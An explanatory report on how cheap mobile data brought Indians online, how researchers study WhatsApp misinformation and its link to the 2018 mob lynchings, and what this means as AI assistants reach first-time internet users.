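# Deploying AI assistants to first-time internet users: lessons from messaging-app misinformation in India

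## How India came online, and which AI assistants now reach its users

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI that answer typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The companies behind them are offering them in India, often free, to a public that includes a great many first-time internet users, meaning people who only recently got regular access to the internet, usually through a smartphone. After 2016, cheap mobile data brought hundreds of millions of Indians online, and many of them used the internet mainly for WhatsApp, Meta's messaging app. Misinformation (false or misleading claims, whether or not the person sharing them knows it) spread there too. Police and newspapers blamed WhatsApp rumours for a series of mob killings in 2018, and researchers have since spent years measuring how such messages spread, who believes them and what helps. Their research is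 the closest thing to a precedent for giving assistants to the same people, although the two technologies work quite differently.

### Cheap data after 2016

Until 2016 mobile internet in India was expensive and mostly urban. Operators had paid heavily at auction for the radio spectrum that carries fast data. According to *WhatsApp Vigilantes*, a study of rumour and mob violence by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues, the companies then concentrated on cities, where they expected customers to spend more, and left the countryside largely on 2G, an older, much slower standard.

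Reliance Jio, a new operator owned by the conglomerate Reliance, broke this arrangement. It started in early September 2016 with a 4G-only network and a promotion that made everything free until 31 December, which it then extended to 31 March 2017, according to TeleGeography's *The Jio Effect*. New customers could sign up quickly by proving their identity electronically through Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. Within six months of launch, the company announced its hundred-millionth subscriber in *Jio Family 100 Million Strong in 170 Days* (2017). That figure is the company's own and counts SIM cards rather than people, and customers could keep a free Jio SIM alongside their old one. Rival operators still had to cut their prices. The industry's average monthly revenue per user, steady at around 120 rupees since mid-2014, had dropped to 82.7 rupees by March 2017.

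The price of a gigabyte of data fell from 269 rupees in 2014 to 11.78 in 2018, according to Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) figures reported by ETV Bharat and Lokmat Times (2019). It has fallen more slowly since then. TRAI's *The Indian Telecom Services Performance Indicators* (2026) gives a price of 7.51 rupees for the first quarter of 2026, and Free Press Journal's *India's Internet Subscriber Base Surges To 1.114 Billion In June 2026* gives 7.13 for the second.

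| Period | Rupees per GB | GB per data subscriber per month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 269 | – | ETV Bharat |
| 2015 | 226 | – | Lokmat Times |
| 2016 | about 75 | – | ETV Bharat |
| 2017 | 19.35 | 4.13 | Lokmat Times |
| 2018 | 11.78 | 7.69 | Lokmat Times |
| January–March 2026 | 7.51 | 26.70 | TRAI |
| April–June 2026 | 7.13 | 28.39 | Free Press Journal |

(The 2026 prices are what operators earn per gigabyte, the earlier ones what subscribers pay on average. The two measures are close, but not identical.)

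The price of mobile data fell by about 95 per cent in three years, and most of the fall came within about two years of Jio's entry. Banaji and colleagues credit Jio with extending wireless infrastructure into rural areas at an unprecedented pace. They also call its free period predatory pricing, accuse the regulator of complicity, and expected an oligopoly to follow. An oligopoly did follow. Jio and its rival Airtel now hold about three quarters of all telephone subscriptions, which matters for the distribution of AI assistants.

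India had about 343 million internet subscriptions in March 2016. TRAI counted 969 million in March 2025, 1,093 million in March 2026 and 1,114 million in June 2026. These figures overstate the number of people online, since someone with two SIM cards counts twice. Towns and cities have 126.8 internet subscriptions for every 100 inhabitants, and the countryside has 48.3. Only 40 per cent of TRAI's subscriptions are rural, but when the industry body IAMAI and the research firm Kantar surveyed people instead, they estimated that 55 per cent of India's 886 million active users in 2024 were rural. Shared phones probably account for part of the difference.

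A government telecom survey in 2025 found a smartphone in about 85 per cent of households, but phones are commonly shared, and a household's phone is often in practice the husband's or the son's. In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 54 per cent of women aged 15 to 49 had a mobile phone that they themselves used. A third of the women had ever used the internet, compared with 57 per cent of the men. Those shares have surely risen since. Banaji and colleagues, who ran focus groups with literate and illiterate users in four large states in 2019, found that men and women differed in access to a smartphone, privacy to use it and money for data. Low literacy is another barrier. The government's labour force survey for 2023–24 put literacy at 81 per cent among people aged seven and over, and at about 75 per cent among women and girls, but many people counted as literate in such a survey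 would struggle with a paragraph of dense text.

### WhatsApp and its encryption

WhatsApp suited these conditions. Users need only a phone number to register, not an e-mail address. The app works on cheap handsets and poor connections, and it costs nothing beyond the data. People who cannot type can send voice notes, photographs or videos. The company reported 200 million monthly users in India in February 2017 and 400 million in mid-2019.

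Users of the app write to one another individually or in groups, and can pass a message they have received on to other chats. The recipient of such a message, called a forward, sees who passed it on but not who first wrote it. Ordinary chats have no ranked feed of strangers' posts like Facebook's, so almost everything in them comes from a person the user knows or a group the user belongs to.

In April 2016, five months before Jio's launch, WhatsApp finished switching on end-to-end encryption for all its users, so that only the sender and receivers can read a message. The sender's phone scrambles the text with a key that the company does not hold, WhatsApp's servers carry the scrambled version, and the receiver's phone restores it with a matching key. The company can still see some information about a message, such as which account contacted which and when, and it can change how the application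 behaves on everyone's phone. But it cannot read the content unless a recipient reports it, so it cannot search messages for a false claim and remove it or attach a warning, as a social network can with public posts. Researchers cannot search private chats either, so they rely on messages that users agree to share, groups that anyone may join, and tiplines, which are phone numbers to which people send suspicious messages for fact-checkers to assess.

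### The assistants arrive

Meta AI launched in India in June 2024 as a chat inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps, first in English and within weeks also in Hindi. For people who use the internet mainly through WhatsApp, it is the easiest assistant to come across because it requires no new app, account or payment. In July 2024, Meta's finance chief called India its largest market, though she gave no number. Questions to Meta AI lack the protection of private chats because Meta's servers must read them to answer them. WhatsApp also changed its terms so that, from January 2026, rival general-purpose assistants could no longer operate on it in the same way.

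Those rivals turned to the method that had worked for Jio. In July 2025 Airtel began giving its roughly 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search service. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, its cheapest paid plan, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month. At the end of October it announced that anyone in the country could have the plan free for a year from 4 November, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Giving Away Year of Free ChatGPT to Lure More India Users* (2025) reported. Two days later Google and Reliance offered Jio customers 18 months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes the stronger Gemini models, beginning with those aged 18 to 25. Because the telephone market is so concentrated, an AI company can offer its assistant to several hundred million people through an agreement with one of two operators. The Google offer required an unlimited 5G plan, however,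 which excluded villagers with second-hand 4G phones.

ChatGPT has the best-documented Indian user base of the assistants. In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly users in India, roughly one for every eleven internet subscriptions. India was then its second-largest market, after the United States. By November it was the largest, according to Prabhjeet Singh, who runs OpenAI's Indian business. He told *The Economic Times* that weekly users had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that he gave neither the January figure nor the current one, so the doubling does not provide a total. If the January figure was close to February's, the total would now be around 200 million, but that is a guess. Singh also did not say how many Indians pay. The first free one-year subscriptions to ChatGPT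 Go expired in November 2026, and he described turning active users into subscribers as the company's challenge.

### Who uses them

ChatGPT's users in India are mostly young. According to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all consumer messages in the country, compared with about a third worldwide, and those aged 18 to 34 send about 80 per cent. A little under 60 per cent of users have typically masculine first names, and the gap between masculine and feminine names narrowed over the preceding year. India also has more students on ChatGPT than any other country (Dhruvaraj, *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally*, 2026). About 35 per cent of Indian messages concern work, slightly more than the global share, and Indian subscribers to the more expensive plans use the data-analysis tool at about four times the global median rate.

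OpenAI presents its young user base as broadly in line with India's population, 40 per cent of which is under 25. The comparison is loose, because most of that 40 per cent are children and the age group in question covers only seven years. ChatGPT's users do skew towards young adults. A user who was 20 in 2026 was ten when Jio launched, and has quite possibly had a smartphone within reach for most of the time since. Most students, programmers and office workers who draft documents with ChatGPT are not first-time internet users, though their parents may be.

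That inference is reasonable, but it has weak points. OpenAI reports shares of messages by age, not shares of people, so a student who writes fifty messages a day outweighs an older farmer who asks one question a week. Users declare their own ages. OpenAI guesses gender from the first name on the account, and on a family's only phone the account may carry the son's name while the mother asks the questions. The company publishes no split between city and village. It ranks the states by how heavily paying users rely on ChatGPT for coding, with Telangana and Karnataka, home to the technology hubs of Hyderabad and Bangalore, at the top. This is consistent with an urban user base but does not establish one. The published charts end in November 2025, before the doubling that Singh described, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the people who joined in 2026 resemble earlier users. OpenAI's *How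 ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (June 2026) describes the company's worldwide user base as growing more diverse. Even if people new to the internet made up only one in twenty of ChatGPT's weekly users in February, they would number five million.

The company is pursuing these users anyway. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, quotes Singh as saying that the next users depend on language and ease of access, and that most of India does not use English as its main language, so the real focus is Hindi and the regional languages. He also mentioned voice and products for cheap Android phones. OpenAI's data suggests there is far to go, because Indian use exceeds the global median for every ChatGPT tool the company measures except Voice Mode, the spoken conversation feature that people who read with difficulty would need most.

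No comparable public figures exist for Meta AI's Indian users. This is a problem because Meta AI has the clearest route to first-time internet users.

### Three terms from the research

Most of the stronger evidence on misinformation in India comes from field experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people or villages to a measure, such as a course on checking rumours, and compare them with others who did not get it. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in schooling, politics, age and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the course. They often assign whole villages because neighbours would soon pass the lessons on to each other. They usually measure the outcome with a survey some weeks later, partly because encryption hides what participants go on to forward.

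Different studies use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individuals' scores spread around the average. The effect is

effect in SD = (average score with the measure − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose untrained people average 50 points on a test of spotting false claims, with a standard deviation of 10, and people who took a course average 52. The effect is 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 moves the average untrained person above about 58 per cent of the untrained group, and an effect of 0.5 moves them above about 69 per cent. A small effect can be worth having if the intervention is cheap and reaches millions.

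Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. Researchers often compute it by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones. Someone who accepts 70 per cent of the true claims in a test and 40 per cent of the false ones has a discernment of 30 points. If a warning lowers those figures to 60 and 30, the person believes fewer falsehoods, but discernment is still 30 points because the warning made them doubt true and false claims equally. If a course lowers belief in false claims to 25 per cent and leaves belief in true claims at 70, discernment rises to 45 points. If a study reports only the drop in belief in false claims, readers can't tell whether discernment improved.

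## How forwarded messages travel and what they carry

When a user forwards a WhatsApp message, the app copies the text, picture or video into another chat, so one video can end up in thousands of unconnected groups. End-to-end encryption hides the copies from WhatsApp, and no researcher has yet traced a message from its creator to its last recipient. But interviews, newspaper investigations and samples of groups document the separate stages of a message's spread, and together they suggest a typical route.

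### One message, step by step

A forwarded message might be an old video of a street fight with a new caption saying that Muslims attacked a Hindu procession last week. Its maker might be a party's media team, a lone activist or a teenager with an editing app or an AI video generator. Parties have the most organised means of distribution, above all the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), the Hindu nationalist party that governs India. The Washington Post's *Inside the vast digital campaign by Hindu nationalists to inflame India* (2023) reports that BJP staff and their allies in the southern state of Karnataka wrote posts that played on the fears of the Hindu majority, and that 150,000 social media workers spread them through WhatsApp groups. According to Rest of World (2024), no other Indian party runs a WhatsApp operation of comparable scale. Rest of World's message data covers only 20 groups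 in one small town, according to Pulitzer Center's *How Digital Witness Lab Analyzed Data From BJP WhatsApp Groups* (2024).

The video goes from the media team to the lowest tier of the party. In Uttar Pradesh, India's most populous state, parties have social media workers for the area around a single polling booth, where about 1,000 voters live. For *What Circulates on Partisan WhatsApp in India?* (2022), Chauchard and Garimella interviewed 2,937 of these workers around the 2019 general election, more than two thirds of them from the BJP. The workers' superiors want them to add as many phone numbers as possible to their groups, so they add people they hardly know, who may not have asked to join. For this reason, CORDIS's *Polarizing Chats?*, a progress report on Chauchard's later research in India and Brazil, describes many large private groups as public or semi-public in practice.

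Other members bring the video into public political groups, which anyone can join through an invitation link on the web. Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, joined 5,839 such groups in India during the 2019 election and counted two groups as linked if they shared a member. Nearly 93 per cent of the groups formed one connected network, with an average of about three steps between groups. Some users belonged to more than 300 groups. A message can cross the country quickly this way, through people who don't know each other.

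Then the video enters groups where people do know each other. A man forwards it to a group for his caste (the hereditary community he was born into), a cousin sees it there and forwards it to the family group, and an aunt sends it on to the village. Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024), in *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, collected data on 164 groups from young men in one village in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Caste and religious groups made up only 13 per cent of the total but accounted for 40 per cent of the messages labelled "forwarded many times". About one in five messages with that label clearly favoured the BJP, which suggests that the party's material spreads beyond the groups its workers run. Vaid (2025), in *How do Indians navigate WhatsApp misinformation?*, describes a 26-year-old woman in New Delhi who was close to her uncle until he began forwarding false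 anti-Muslim messages to the family group.

The traffic is less centrally directed than this route implies. Chauchard and Garimella compared the BJP groups with the NaMo app, where party officials publish their own material, and found that only 19 per cent of the app's content appeared in the groups. Members shared other content far more often.

### What the receiver sees

The video appears on the receiver's phone under the name of the cousin who forwarded it, with the time he sent it. A small "Forwarded" label above it changes to "Forwarded many times" after a chain of at least five forwards. The message doesn't show who made the video or when the fight happened, so a clip from years ago looks as new as a recent one. The receiver learns the place and occasion only if the caption gives them, and here the caption is false. If someone in the caste group pointed out that the video was old, that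 reply stays in the caste group, because forwarding copies a message without the conversation around it. The receiver can judge the video only by the clip itself and the cousin's name, and many people give a lot of weight to the name.

The label reflects the length of the forwarding chain, which is a poor guide to how many people received the message. Each message carries a count that rises by one with every forward. If a party worker forwards a new video to fifty groups, every copy has a count of one and none gets the label, while a good-morning greeting passed from person to person gets it after five forwards. Anyone who saves the video and sends it as a new message resets the count. Researchers have still used the label to choose which messages to fact-check, because it is the only sign of popularity that an encrypted message carries.

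### How researchers get into encrypted chats

Public groups are the easiest to study. Melo and colleagues ran a program that followed invitation links, joined the groups and saved everything posted there. They traced pictures, which usually travel unaltered, using a short code computed from each picture's overall pattern of light and dark. Two copies get the same code even if one is slightly smaller or more compressed, so the researchers could search every group for the code and note when it appeared. The method doesn't need users' help, but the groups it reaches are unusual. Local leaders or people with party ties ran most of them, and *Synopsis* (2025), a paper on measuring encrypted chats without exposing their content, attributes the overwhelming majority of WhatsApp messages to private groups.

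To get access to the party groups, Chauchard and Garimella went back to 1,547 of the workers and asked to be added. Of these workers, 87 per cent named the main group they ran. Some 52 per cent agreed to add the researchers' phone number to it. Some groups were then lost because of technical failures, because workers forgot to add the number, or because the groups were inactive. That left 533 groups, or 34 per cent of those the researchers had asked to join.

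Researchers can study messages in ordinary private groups only if a member shares them. In *WhatsApp Explorer*, Garimella and Chauchard (2024) describe a tool they built for this kind of "data donation". A field worker visits a person at home, explains the study and asks for consent. The participant then uses their own phone to scan a QR code on the field worker's tablet, as they would to link WhatsApp to a laptop. The tablet lists the participant's groups and preselects those with at least four members and 15 messages in the past two weeks. The participant unticks any they want to exclude. The tool copies the past two months of messages and, if the participant agrees, those of the next two months. Software removes names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses and blurs faces before the researchers see the messages, and the field worker never sees them. A few weeks later, the participant receives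 a reward, such as phone credit.

The other members of the group have not given their consent. Garimella and Chauchard rely on anonymisation to protect them and concede that it cannot be perfect. *Synopsis* adds that the tool's central server keeps the full text of messages, except for the details the software removes.

Donated data also leaves out most conversations. Participants in an Indian pilot had about 140 one-to-one conversations and 16 groups each on their phones, and only about three of those groups qualified for donation. One-to-one messages, such as those a mother forwards to her daughter, are not collected. When the researchers tried to recruit people at random in one district of Uttar Pradesh in August 2023, no more than 15 per cent of those contacted donated anything. More than half had no smartphone, no mobile data at the time, or too little activity on WhatsApp. Young men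 donated at almost three times the average rate. Donated chats probably reveal least about first-time internet users, especially women who share a phone. Anyone who asked users to donate their conversations with AI assistants would face the same difficulty, but an assistant's maker usually holds the conversations and could measure them itself.

### Most pictures vanish within days

Melo and colleagues collected about 509,000 distinct images from 362,739 Indian users between mid-March and 1 June 2019. They measured an image's lifetime as the time between its first and last appearance in the groups they had joined. Across India, Brazil and Indonesia, 80 per cent of images that appeared in at least two of the groups they had joined lasted no more than two days. In India, only 44,731 images, or about 9 per cent, appeared in more than one. An image could also have kept circulating in family chats,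 which the data didn't cover, after it last appeared in these groups.

In India, more than half of repeat posts of an image came within ten minutes of the previous one. When the researchers looked into why, they found more automated, spam-like posting there than in the other two countries. But in India and Brazil, about 20 per cent of shares came more than a week after an image first appeared, and a few images were still being shared two months later. A fact-check that takes two days to write comes too late for most images but could still be useful for those that keep circulating.

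The researchers wanted the data in order to simulate the effect of forwarding limits, and they did not check which images were false.

### How much of it is false

Estimates of the share of misinformation run from a few per cent to more than a quarter, and the lowest, surprisingly, comes from groups run by party workers. Chauchard and Garimella had people classify a random sample of about 40,000 images posted in these groups over nine months. Only a few per cent were misinformation or hateful content, and roughly half were not partisan at all. Much of what members posted was entertainment or greetings and good wishes, many decorated with gods. Most of the groups did contain some false or hateful material, however, and it formed an important part of what BJP groups posted about minorities.

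Workers with something to hide may have kept the researchers out. Chauchard and Garimella report that the workers who let them in were about as likely to belong to the BJP, and to its most hard-line wings, as those in the full sample. Ordinary members, who wrote most of the posts, did not know that anyone was watching. This makes the concern less serious, but the groups they saw could still differ from the two thirds they did not see. A bigger problem may be that they examined only images, since nearly half of the false messages in the Jharkhand village were videos.

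The village study produced the highest Indian figure. A local researcher recruited 31 men aged 21 to 34, all Hindu, in a village with a large Muslim minority and a history of Hindu-Muslim tension and mob violence. The men's groups, which had a median of 33 members, yielded 53,389 messages from June to August 2023, 604 of them labelled "forwarded many times". A fact-checker who had grown up in the village judged 158 of the 604, or 26 per cent, to be misinformation. Much of this misinformation praised the BJP, attacked the opposition Congress party or told Hindus that their religion was under threat, and 44 per cent of it was anti-Muslim. One message repeated the myth of "love jihad", a supposed plot by Muslim men to lure Hindu women.

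Fact-checking organisations had already debunked 60 of the 158, and some of the stories were nearly a decade old. A group member objected in only one case. The researchers found no fact-checks in any format among the viral messages. They suspect that fact-checks never reach these groups, but fact-checks would also be missing from the viral messages if they arrived and nobody passed them on. The same researchers collected viral messages from students in Indonesia and a mixed group of volunteers in Colombia, and found that 30.5 and 10.5 per cent respectively were misinformation.

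Thirty-one men in one village are weak evidence about India, but a much larger donation study has since tested the finding. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) uses 5.2 million messages from 5,953 groups, which 3,500 people in Uttar Pradesh donated between October 2023 and June 2024. The researchers picked 100 villages at random and filled quotas for age, caste and religion in each, but did not try to represent women. About 1.5 per cent of the messages had the "forwarded many times" label. A professional fact-checker examined all 2,019 distinct items with the label from October to December 2023 and found that 401 (20 per cent) were misinformation. The published categories leave 242 items unaccounted for, and without them the share would be 23 per cent. The larger sample gives a slightly lower figure than the village.

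| Groups | What coders checked | Share false | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public political groups, 2019 | Images | roughly 10% | earlier work cited by Garimella and colleagues |
| Party workers' groups, Uttar Pradesh, from 2019 | About 40,000 random images | a few per cent, including hateful content | Chauchard and Garimella |
| Private groups, one Jharkhand village, 2023 | 604 messages labelled "forwarded many times" | 26% | Garimella and colleagues |
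| Private groups, 100 villages in Uttar Pradesh, late 2023 | 2,019 items labelled "forwarded many times" | 20% | Liu and colleagues |

These figures do not show that private groups are several times as false as party groups, because the party figure is a share of all images, while the two private figures are shares of the roughly one message in a hundred that has been through a long chain. The same group could produce both kinds of figure. Among 1,000 messages, 11 would have the label and three of those would be false. If 2 per cent of the other 989 were also false, the group would contain about 23 false messages, or 2.3 per cent, which is close to what Chauchard and Garimella found. The 2 per cent is invented, since nobody has checked the ordinary messages in the donated groups. The Jharkhand data gives only a minimum of 0.3 per cent, based on 158 known falsehoods among 53,389 messages.

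Popularity has the same effect elsewhere. Melo and colleagues cite a Brazilian fact-checking agency that examined 61 of the most-shared images in public groups and found only 10 per cent of them true. Differences in year, format and coders also matter, but their effects cannot be separated using these studies.

The numbers are smaller still for the individual user. Over two months, the 31 men's groups produced about 1,700 messages per man, of which about five were viral falsehoods. Men who shared a group will each have seen more than these averages. The false messages were a small share of the total, but each came from a relative, a neighbour or a fellow caste member, and almost never with a correction.

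### How far false messages go

Liu and colleagues also tried to estimate how many groups a false message reaches. Their data shows when an item first appeared in each donated group, but not which group it came from. They inferred the likely path from the timing, on the assumption that one group is more likely to have passed a message to another if the second received it soon afterwards. Then they scaled up. They guessed that they had seen about 2 per cent of all groups and worked out which complete tree of forwards would best explain the fragments. Two numbers describe such a tree, the average number of further groups to which each group passes the message (*b*) and the number of steps from first group to last (*h*). The number of groups in the tree is

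groups reached = (*b*^(*h*+1) − 1) ÷ (*b* − 1).

With *b* = 3 and *h* = 2, for example, the message reaches 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 groups. Liu and colleagues estimate *b* at 3.68 and *h* at 4.86 for misinformation, 3.47 and 4.77 for harmless messages labelled "forwarded many times", and 2.85 and 4.50 for all the messages they had not checked. Because small differences compound at every step, the formula gives very roughly 770 groups for misinformation, 530 for harmless viral messages and 170 for the rest. Hate speech and political propaganda travelled slightly further than misinformation. Video helped messages spread a little, but format alone did not explain the differences.

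The paper's main result is that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, but the comparison is uneven because the fact-checker looked for harmful messages only among items that had already gone viral, and most of the normal messages had not. Harmful messages reach a little under twice as many people as harmless viral ones, and the gap is smaller still for misinformation alone. The ranking holds when the researchers vary their 2 per cent guess between 1 and 5 per cent. The absolute numbers are much less reliable. In a test on simulated messages, the method overestimated the number of steps for short-lived ones by roughly 17 to 25 per cent, and it assumes that every group had the same chance of entering the sample.

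"Reach" here also means belonging to a group where the message appeared. Someone who belongs to 16 groups and mutes half of them counts as reached whether or not she opened the video. Even people who watched it may not have cared about it. In *Misinformation on WhatsApp*, an interview about his years of collecting this data, Garimella (2026) raises the possibility that misinformation on the app does not have the effects everyone assumed.

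## How much harm can be traced to forwarded messages

Garimella's doubt about the effects of misinformation on WhatsApp is hard to reconcile with the events that first drew attention to it. In 2017 and 2018, Indian mobs killed dozens of people they took for child kidnappers, after warnings about kidnappers spread on the app. Yet when researchers later paid people to use WhatsApp less before elections, the participants saw fewer false claims, but their beliefs remained much the same as everyone else's.

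### Five deaths in Rainpada

On Sunday 1 July 2018 five men got off a bus in Rainpada, a village in the western state of Maharashtra. They belonged to the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms, and had travelled about 300 miles to a market. The Quint, an Indian news site, gives their names as Bharat Shankar Bhosale, Dadarao Shankar Bhosale, Raju Bhosale, Bharat Malwe and Anagu Ingole. Pulitzer Center's *How WhatsApp Fuels Fake News and Violence in India* (2018) gives the fullest account of the day, drawing on police officers and relatives.

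The men sat down under a tree to eat and gave a biscuit to a young girl. For about a week, people in the area had been forwarding WhatsApp messages about gangs that stole children, in one version to sell their kidneys and hearts. Villagers asked the men who they were and where they came from, and a crowd began to beat them. Some bystanders got the men into the village council's office and locked them in for their own protection. Over the next 40 minutes the crowd outside grew into the thousands, broke in and beat all five to death. Police set out from a town 25 miles away just after 11 and took almost an hour to arrive. They arrested 23 people soon afterwards, with the help of bystanders' videos, and five more during the investigation.

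An assistant police inspector, Hemant Patil, showed a reporter a video that his colleagues believed had spread the fear. It shows photographs of dead children lying in rows, half covered with sheets, while a voice tells parents to look out for child snatchers. The photographs are real, but the children died in the August 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria. Banaji and colleagues collected messages that seem to use the same pictures, with nearly the same script in several Indian languages. The narrator says the crime happened in another Indian state, warns that the gang has recently arrived in the area, and asks people to share the message and help catch the culprits.

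The police account makes the link to WhatsApp likely, but it does not establish how many of the attackers had watched the video or heard about it from a neighbour. It also does not show that anyone used a phone to summon the crowd, which could have gathered without one because it was a market day.

Another video has been linked to more deaths. A Pakistani charity, Roshni Helpline, commissioned it in 2016 to warn parents in Karachi. Two men on a motorbike snatch a boy from a street cricket game, then bring him back and unfurl a banner about how quickly a child can disappear. Someone cut off the ending, and the shortened version spread in Jharkhand in 2017, where reporters linked it to seven deaths. Karen Rebelo of BOOM, a fact-checking newsroom in Mumbai, found the original and published her findings on 23 May 2017, thirteen months before the Rainpada killings, in an article that also explained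 the Syrian photographs. The shortened video reappeared in 2018 in the southern state of Tamil Nadu, where a mob killed an elderly woman. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* attributes an estimated ten deaths to its circulation in June 2018, when the accompanying messages placed the scene in Bangalore.

That June a mob in the north-eastern state of Assam killed Nilotpal Das and Abhijeet Nath, two men from Guwahati who had stopped at a village to ask for directions. According to the police, villagers took them for the kidnappers they had read about on WhatsApp. DW's *Social media fuels mob attacks in India* (2018) mentions a more specific rumour, that the two had driven off with a boy in a black SUV. A widely shared clip of the killing shows Das pleading that he is Assamese. The general warnings had made villagers suspicious of strangers, and the SUV rumour directed that suspicion at Das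 and Nath.

Banaji and colleagues find that in almost every documented lynching, people used WhatsApp or a similar service in at least three ways: to circulate accusations about the victims, to assemble the mob quickly, and afterwards to share pictures of the violence, which caused further fear. An AI assistant might also give a user a false story about strangers, but it does not assemble a mob or share pictures of the violence.

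This is one reason to take seriously the legal scholar Chinmayi Arun's argument that the rumours behind the lynchings are better treated as incitement to violence than as disinformation (Arun, 2019). The kidnapping messages support her, because they ask the public to help catch criminals who are supposedly nearby. Whether a message is true also matters less if it is treated as incitement. If Das and Nath had taken a boy, a message that set a mob on them would still have been a crime against them. Fact-checkers can show that a video comes from Karachi, but the police are responsible for protecting two men from a crowd.

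### Why the death tolls differ

Police and officials estimated in 2018 that mobs had killed more than two dozen people, but the government kept no official tally. Counts by newspapers and researchers range from 20 to nearly 50.

| Reported by | Period | Deaths | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chitravanshi, for the news agency AFP | two months to mid-July 2018 | 20 | – |
| The Round Table | June and July 2018 | at least 27 | – |
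| BBC | two years to July 2018 | at least 31 | 23 |
| IndiaSpend, cited by Pulitzer Center | January 2017 to July 2018 | 33 | 69 |
| Lowy Institute | from the start of 2017 to mid-2018 | 36 | about 70 |
| Banaji and colleagues | to mid-2019 | over 40 | – |

The counts differ partly because they cover different periods. *When fake news sparks violence* (Chitravanshi, 2018) counts 20 deaths in the worst two months alone, and Scroll.in's *The Big Story*, an editorial from early July, also counts at least 20. The Round Table, a journal of Commonwealth affairs, counts at least 27 in nine states by the end of July. Counts over longer periods include the 2017 killings in Jharkhand, whose number is uncertain. Chitravanshi gives six deaths there, the Pulitzer Center seven, and the Centre for Internet and Society's *Death By WhatsApp* at least nine.

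Counts of attacks vary much more than counts of deaths, because the BBC counted only fatal attacks, while IndiaSpend, a data journalism outlet, included those the victims survived. Five of the 33 deaths IndiaSpend recorded were from a single attack in Rainpada, so at least 40 of its 69 attacks killed nobody. The BBC's journalists searched more than 30 million English-language articles, picked out 6,000 incidents and confirmed each death through at least two further reputable sources. They will have missed killings reported only in Hindi or Tamil newspapers.

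It is also hard to decide which killings to attribute to a forwarded message. *WhatsApp curbs India service after lynchings* (Sturdee, 2018) includes people whom mobs accused of kidnapping "and other crimes". A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, counts about 70 attacks set off by rumours on social media, not just WhatsApp. Usually a police officer or reporter linked a killing to a message afterwards, by asking villagers what they had been hearing. Even a careful total therefore counts killings that followed rumours, some of which had also spread by word of mouth.

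These figures exclude attacks on people whom mobs accused of killing or smuggling cows, which are sacred to most Hindus. Banaji and colleagues cite a database with 302 victims in 127 such incidents since 2012, but do not make clear how many of the 302 died. Most victims of the kidnapping rumours were simply strangers to the area, while the cow attacks mainly hit Muslims and Dalits, the castes that Hindu tradition treated as untouchable.

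### Ignorance or prejudice

Many officials and commentators blamed the killings on inexperienced users. Brijesh Singh, who ran Maharashtra's cyber police, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter, "You have 4G with a smartphone and an idiot holding it." The reporter's article describes first-time internet users as especially vulnerable to manipulation. *Mob Lynchings in India* (2018), a brief from the Singapore research institute ISAS, observes that the attacks usually took place in rural and remote areas and the attackers were usually poor and unemployed. The Centre for Internet and Society's report on Jharkhand describes villagers who had never heard of fake news.

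But villagers in Jharkhand had some reason to be afraid. The same report explains that traffickers had long been abducting girls from the state and forcing them to work elsewhere. People who believed the false messages already knew that the danger of abduction was real, so they were less gullible than Singh's remark suggests.

The main challenge to the inexperience theory is the study by Banaji, Bhat and colleagues at the London School of Economics. In 2019 they spoke to about 275 WhatsApp users in 65 long interviews and 16 focus groups, and to ten experts. They also examined more than 1,000 messages that participants gave them. They found no simple link between what they call functional media literacy, such as the ability to search for a claim or edit a video, and sharing misinformation. They concluded that prejudice and ideology, rather than ignorance, usually led people to spread the false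 claims that contribute to lynching. The most active spreaders were typically urban or small-town Hindu men of upper or middle caste, often with a university education, who knew how to doctor a video.

In the interviews, a student in Ujjain said that most fake messages came from villagers who could not read. Minutes later he described four videos he had received after the Pulwama bombing, which killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir in February 2019. He had shared them before he found out that three were fake. A young man in another town, asked about a video of a man apparently killing a cow, said that sometimes you have to share such things because what Muslims do is wrong. But a group of middle-aged men in Bhopal, who had the skill to check a picture and no ideological reason not to, had worked out that one of a beggar with a supposedly kidnapped child was a montage after someone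 zoomed in on it.

Banaji and colleagues explain the child-kidnapping rumours differently. They found no pattern of caste or religion among attackers or victims, and they attribute the sharing to a general mistrust of strangers and to trust in the sender and the group. Some people thought that passing on a warning was a civic duty, and some men wanted to be first with local news. The researchers also mention the naivety of older users who believe whatever a respected acquaintance forwards, which is fairly close to the view they set out to criticise. Their finding about prejudice fits the cow killings much better than it fits Rainpada, and commentators who use it to explain all "WhatsApp lynchings" overstate it.

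The researchers still reject the idea that novices were the main source of the kidnapping rumours. They describe the typical sender as a man over 30 in a small town or village, of any religion, with medium to high digital skills. People with cheap phones, little data and little skill, many of them women, hardly forwarded anything. This doesn't show who believed the messages. A new phone owner may never forward a video but still be frightened by it, or hear about it from a nephew and join a crowd. Neither the officials nor the researchers compared the people arrested in places like Rainpada with neighbours who stayed at home, the comparison that could best settle the matter.

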